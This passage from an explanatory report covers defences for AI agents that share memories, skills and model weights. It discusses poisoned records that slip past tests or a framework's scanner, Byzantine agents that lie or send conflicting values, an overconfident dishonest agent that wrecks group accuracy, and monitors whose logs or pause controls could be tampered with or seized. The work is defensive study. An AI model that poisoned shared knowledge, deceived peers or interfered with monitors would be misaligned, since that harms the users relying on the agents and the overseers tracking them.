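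It also matters whether a memory keeps its source when an agent summarises it. Chen and colleagues report another benchmark in which, in 16.9% of cases, agents took actions that the original source had no authority to request. When each memory carried a label showing its source's authority, the rate fell to zero in 350 test pairs, and success on permitted tasks hardly changed (39.7% and 40.0%).

Provenance can describe the agent as well as the content. *AI Identity* (2026) reviews standards for both. C2PA attaches a signed history to a file, showing which model made it, from what inputs and with what edits. SLSA and Sigstore can provide a similar history of how developers trained, adjusted and deployed a model. None of them shows whether an agent still behaves as it did when it received its identity and permissions. This gap matters most for agents that learn from each other, because an agent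 with valid credentials may have learned from a bad record since receiving them.

### Testing it before use

Soltoggio and colleagues suggest that agents could rely on a close circle of trusted peers or, more effectively, test the knowledge they receive before using it.

Suppose 1,000 records arrive and 20 of them are bad. A test catches 90% of the bad records and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

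| | Good records | Bad records |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 931 | 2 |
| Rejected | 49 | 18 |

The share of bad records falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but 49 of the 67 records the agent rejects, nearly three quarters, are good. A second, independent test would catch most of the remaining bad records but raise the number of good ones lost to about 96. Repeating the same test would probably achieve little, because a record that passed once is likely to pass again.

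Tests are least likely to reveal harm that appears only in rare conditions. If a record causes harm in one situation in 1,000, a hundred randomly chosen tests have about a 10% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 tests. Chen and colleagues warn that a run without visible harm doesn't show that a record is safe, since nothing in the run may have triggered the harm.

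Records that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. One tool that Chen and colleagues describe therefore checks a new skill against those an agent already has. They also recommend running the agent on the same set of tasks with and without the new record. The comparison should cover the agent's behaviour as well as its success rate, because an agent might finish just as many tasks but stop asking for confirmation, or start using tools it doesn't need.

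A test is of little use if knowledge can enter by another route. Lin and colleagues examined Hermes, a framework whose agents write their own memories and skills. Its built-in security scanner blocked only 1 of 40 harmful items on the route agents used to save what they had learned. In a different study, reviewed by Chen and colleagues, agents saw a warning when they read and rewrote a borrowed skill. The warning cut the measured attack rate from 20–42% to under 2% across six models, but it also made agents up to 11.7 percentage points less likely to copy harmless code.

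### Combining reports so that a few cannot dominate

When several peers report on the same thing, an agent can combine their reports in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. Suppose five peers report 10, 11, 12, 11 and 100. The mean is 28.8, far from any of the reports. The median, or middle value, is 11. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, is 11.3. Agents can combine neural networks by taking the median or trimmed mean of each weight separately.

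Robust rules fail if too many agents are dishonest. Researchers call an agent Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether from malice or malfunction. When a server combines the reports, no method can give useful guarantees once half of the agents are Byzantine. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that the limit is lower when honest agents have different data. Write ∇fᵢ for the change that agent *i*'s data call for in the model, and ∇f for the average over honest agents. They assume that

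average of |∇fᵢ − ∇f|² ≤ G² + B² |∇f|²

G is the disagreement that remains when the average change is zero, and B measures how much the disagreement can grow with the size of that average. The Byzantine share must then stay below 1/(2 + B²). That limit is one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1, and one sixth when B is 2.

Even below the limit, some error is unavoidable in the worst case. With *k* Byzantine agents out of *n*, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

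G² × *k* ÷ (*n* − (2 + B²)*k*)

For ten agents and B = 1, the fraction is 1/7 with one Byzantine agent, 2/4 with two and 3/1 with three. The unavoidable error is therefore 21 times as large with three Byzantine agents as with one.

Without a server, Byzantine agents can also send different values to different neighbours. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, study how agents can still average values with their neighbours when this happens. If every agent is linked to every other, the limit on the share of Byzantine agents is one third. Their method applies a robust rule to the differences between an agent's value and its neighbours' values. One such rule caps the size of each difference, which limits how much any one neighbour can change the agent's value. For example, an agent at 11 with neighbours at 10, 12 and 100 might move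 by a quarter of the summed differences. It would move to 33.25 without a cap, but only to 11.5 if each difference were capped at 2.

A serious drawback of these rules is that an honest agent with unusual data looks much like a dishonest one. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) used 20 honest machines to train a model to read handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the machines held different kinds of data. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while taking the median of each weight reached only 80.4% because it in effect excluded the machines with the rarer digits.

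Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to put the reports into small random groups, average each group, and apply the robust rule to those averages. The averages differ less than the original reports, so the rule discards less honest information. But one bad report spoils its group's average. If 2 of 20 agents are dishonest and the groups are pairs, up to 2 of the 10 averages are bad, so the bad share can double from 10% to 20%. Limiting how far each report can move the result also did well in their test, reaching 98.8% without grouping.

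Language-model agents can't take the median of written answers, but they can judge them. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number and only if they score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. The paper compares this method with one in which agents trust the confidence their peers report. In each group of seven, four agents ran on a stronger model, two ran on a weaker one, and one gave wrong answers with complete confidence. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of all seven agents before and after they communicated in a fully connected group.

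| Questions | Trusting reported confidence | Scoring the answers themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.7 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 54.1 |
| Common sense | 69.0 → 14.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 |

One overconfident agent that lied was enough to ruin the first method's results. The second method prevented this damage but added almost nothing to accuracy. Across three network shapes, the change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.0, although Lee and colleagues say the method consistently improves performance. It also needs more calls to a language model, with seven agents making 49 calls for three rounds of discussion, compared with 7 if each answers alone.

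Agents that can check an answer may withstand far more dishonest peers than the classical guarantees allow. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven agents reached consensus on school mathematics even when six were malicious. This probably worked because an agent can redo a sum without relying on a vote, so the result may not hold for claims that no agent can check for itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the classical guarantees assume predictable agents and a fixed, known number of bad ones. Language-model agents are unpredictable, and the number of bad ones can grow as a harmful record spreads.

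### Limiting links between subgroups

A group can limit the damage from a bad record by dividing itself into subgroups with few links between them. A bad record with a reproduction number of 1.8 eventually reaches about 73% of a well-mixed group. That is about 730 agents in a single group of 1,000, but about 73 if the group is split into ten isolated subgroups of 100.

When a few links connect the subgroups, how far the record spreads depends on how often it crosses them. If each of the 73 agents has a 1% chance of passing it to another subgroup, one outbreak starts about 0.7 others on average, and the spread dies out. If the chance is 2%, one outbreak starts about 1.5 others, and the record can spread through the whole group.

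Useful knowledge has to cross the same links. In the MOSAIC experiments, each of the 28 maze-solving agents had six peers with related tasks. If the designers had divided the agents at random into four subgroups of seven, each would have kept only 1.3 of those peers on average. Agents working on harder mazes would often have lost the help they got from agents working on easier ones. Dividing the agents by type of maze would have kept all six peers together, but similar agents may share the same weaknesses.

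Separation is probably most harmful when a few agents hold knowledge that everyone needs, and least harmful on problems with many tempting partial solutions, where small subgroups did better than a fully connected group in Nisioti and colleagues' study.

Cutting links can also undermine robust averaging. Gaucher and colleagues use a number called algebraic connectivity to measure how well the honest agents are linked. Twelve honest agents that are all linked to each other have a connectivity of 12 and, at the theoretical limit, could tolerate six dishonest agents. If the twelve form two groups of six joined by a single link, the connectivity falls to about 0.26, which is too low to guarantee that the whole group can tolerate even one dishonest neighbour. Each group of six could still agree safely within itself, so separation suits agents that don't need one common model.

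A group can check the information that crosses a link instead of cutting the link. Chen and colleagues describe a system that examines memories when an agent writes them, when they move from a private store to a shared one, and when another agent reuses them. It reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% on another. A group could run quick tests inside each subgroup and keep slow, resource-intensive ones for the few records that leave it.

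### Watching the exchange as a whole

Some problems aren't visible in any single agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about each article. It got about 96% right at first but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite cut accuracy by about 6% of its previous level, a loss that a reviewer who saw only one step might well accept.

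Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring networks of agents as well as individual agents. For shared knowledge, the most useful things to record are:

- who introduced each record, and what it was based on
- who received it, tested it, adopted it or rejected it
- whether an agent used it as background, as evidence or as an instruction
- which summaries, skills and training runs drew on it

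With these records, a monitor can estimate a reproduction number while a record is still spreading. If 5 agents adopt it in one round, 9 in the next and 16 in the one after, each round is about 1.8 times as large as the last. Growth shows which records most urgently need a closer test, but it isn't a sign of harm on its own, since good discoveries spread the same way. Other warning signs are many confirmations that all trace to one source, agents that become more alike without getting better results, and one agent or store that suddenly handles much more of the traffic.

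People may be too slow to respond when a record spreads unusually fast, so a group could automatically pause sharing of the record until someone has tested it. Hammond and colleagues mention a similar mechanism, the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Agents should not be able to change the monitor's logs or controls. Monitoring also exposes what agents exchange on behalf of their owners, so Hammond and colleagues call for methods that protect privacy. Recording identifiers and links, and opening the content only when there is a warning sign, would reduce the intrusion.

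### Recalling what agents have already learned

Deleting a bad record and every known copy may not be enough, because agents may already have merged it into a summary, written a skill based on it or trained on it. Chen and colleagues call the resulting summaries, skills and models the record's descendants, and they cite a case in which a skill survived the deletion of the record behind it. They recommend that agents stop using the record and trace its descendants before deleting anything. Deleting first may destroy the evidence needed to find the remaining descendants. A recall can cover only the descendants that someone has found, so a report on it should also list what nobody could inspect.

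Knowledge in a network's weights is harder to take back. In the earlier example of blending masks, the weighted numbers for one connection added up to 0.1, so it switched on. If the first peer's mask, which contributed 0.4, turns out to be bad, removing it leaves −0.3, and the connection should be off. An agent can do this calculation only if it has kept each mask and its weight in the blend, but MOSAIC agents merge the masks before the next exchange. Any training since the blend has also adjusted the agent's own mask to work with the bad one, and subtracting the bad mask doesn't undo that.

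Developers can restore an older copy of the agent instead. If the agent saves a copy every seven days and adopted the bad record ten days ago, the last clean copy is between 10 and 17 days old. The agent loses everything it has learned since that copy, unless it kept enough of its experience to retrain without the bad record.

Machine unlearning aims to avoid that loss by removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. The methods don't yet do this reliably. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a January survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. Guaranteeing that a model has forgotten something remains an unsolved problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a February paper, describes current techniques as fragile and studies how removed knowledge can return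 when a model trains further. This is a particular problem for agents that never stop training.

The form in which agents share knowledge affects how easily they can withdraw it. An agent can delete a text record exactly, but Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely roll back a change to a model's weights. Separate masks or modules fall in between. If a bad skill has its own mask and no agent has blended that mask with others, deleting the mask removes the skill.

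A recall also has to prevent the record from coming back. Suppose it reaches 990 of 1,000 agents and they all delete the record. The other ten still have it, and with a reproduction number of 1.8 it will almost certainly spread again. The agents that deleted it need to keep a notice to reject it, and newcomers and agents that were offline need that notice too. Even then, a reworded version may get past the notice. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs reach a record's descendants or last once agents resume learning.

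### Who answers when nobody ran the exchange

Suppose one company's agent misreads a medical guideline. A second company's agent merges the mistake into a shared lesson, and a hospital's agent follows the lesson and harms a patient. Good provenance records would show this chain, but not how much blame each organisation deserves.

Hammond and colleagues point out that it is often unclear who is liable for harm caused by even one agent. Liability often depends on whether someone with a duty to take reasonable care failed to do so. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, possibly neither is liable. Few court cases show what developers and users should expect from an AI agent. Where several parties are responsible, one existing legal option is joint and several liability, under which the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and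 they then divide the cost among themselves. This helps the injured person only after a court has decided who is responsible.

Shared responsibility may also make everyone less careful. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. They suggest that regulators set security standards for groups of agents in safety-critical fields and hold organisations responsible for deploying insecure ones. Agent identifiers would help by linking each agent to someone accountable for it.

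Even in a group with no central authority, someone deployed each agent, and someone usually provided the board, store or protocol. In July 2026, one company ran all the agents, so it was fairly clear whom to ask. It is harder to know in an open network whose members belong to many owners in different countries.

Safeguards could themselves bring back a central authority, though some need one much less than others.

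| Safeguard | What agents can do alone | What may need a common body |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and provenance | Sign messages, check signatures, keep histories | Linking a key to a real owner |
| Testing | Run their own tests | Keeping shared tests up to date |
| Robust combining | Discard or cap extreme reports | Estimating how many agents may be dishonest |
| Separation | Choose whom to trust | Setting boundaries for the whole group |
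| Monitoring | Report what they see nearby | Putting the reports together |
| Recall | Delete, reject and pass on notices | Deciding disputes and confirming that a recall is complete |

Agents can do most of the work in the first three rows themselves. Monitoring and recall strengthen the case for a central authority, because someone has to see the whole group and act quickly. Several independent monitors could share that job, with each agent deciding whose warnings to follow. But agents might then disagree about a recall, and those that ignored it would keep the bad record in circulation.

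A monitor that only reads and warns isn't a central authority in the sense used here, because it doesn't assign work, decide who learns what or approve exchanges. A monitor that can pause the sharing of a record has part of that power. Limiting each pause to an hour and letting the agents' owners appeal would leave it far weaker than the server in federated learning. But anyone who gained control of it could use it to stop a correction from spreading.
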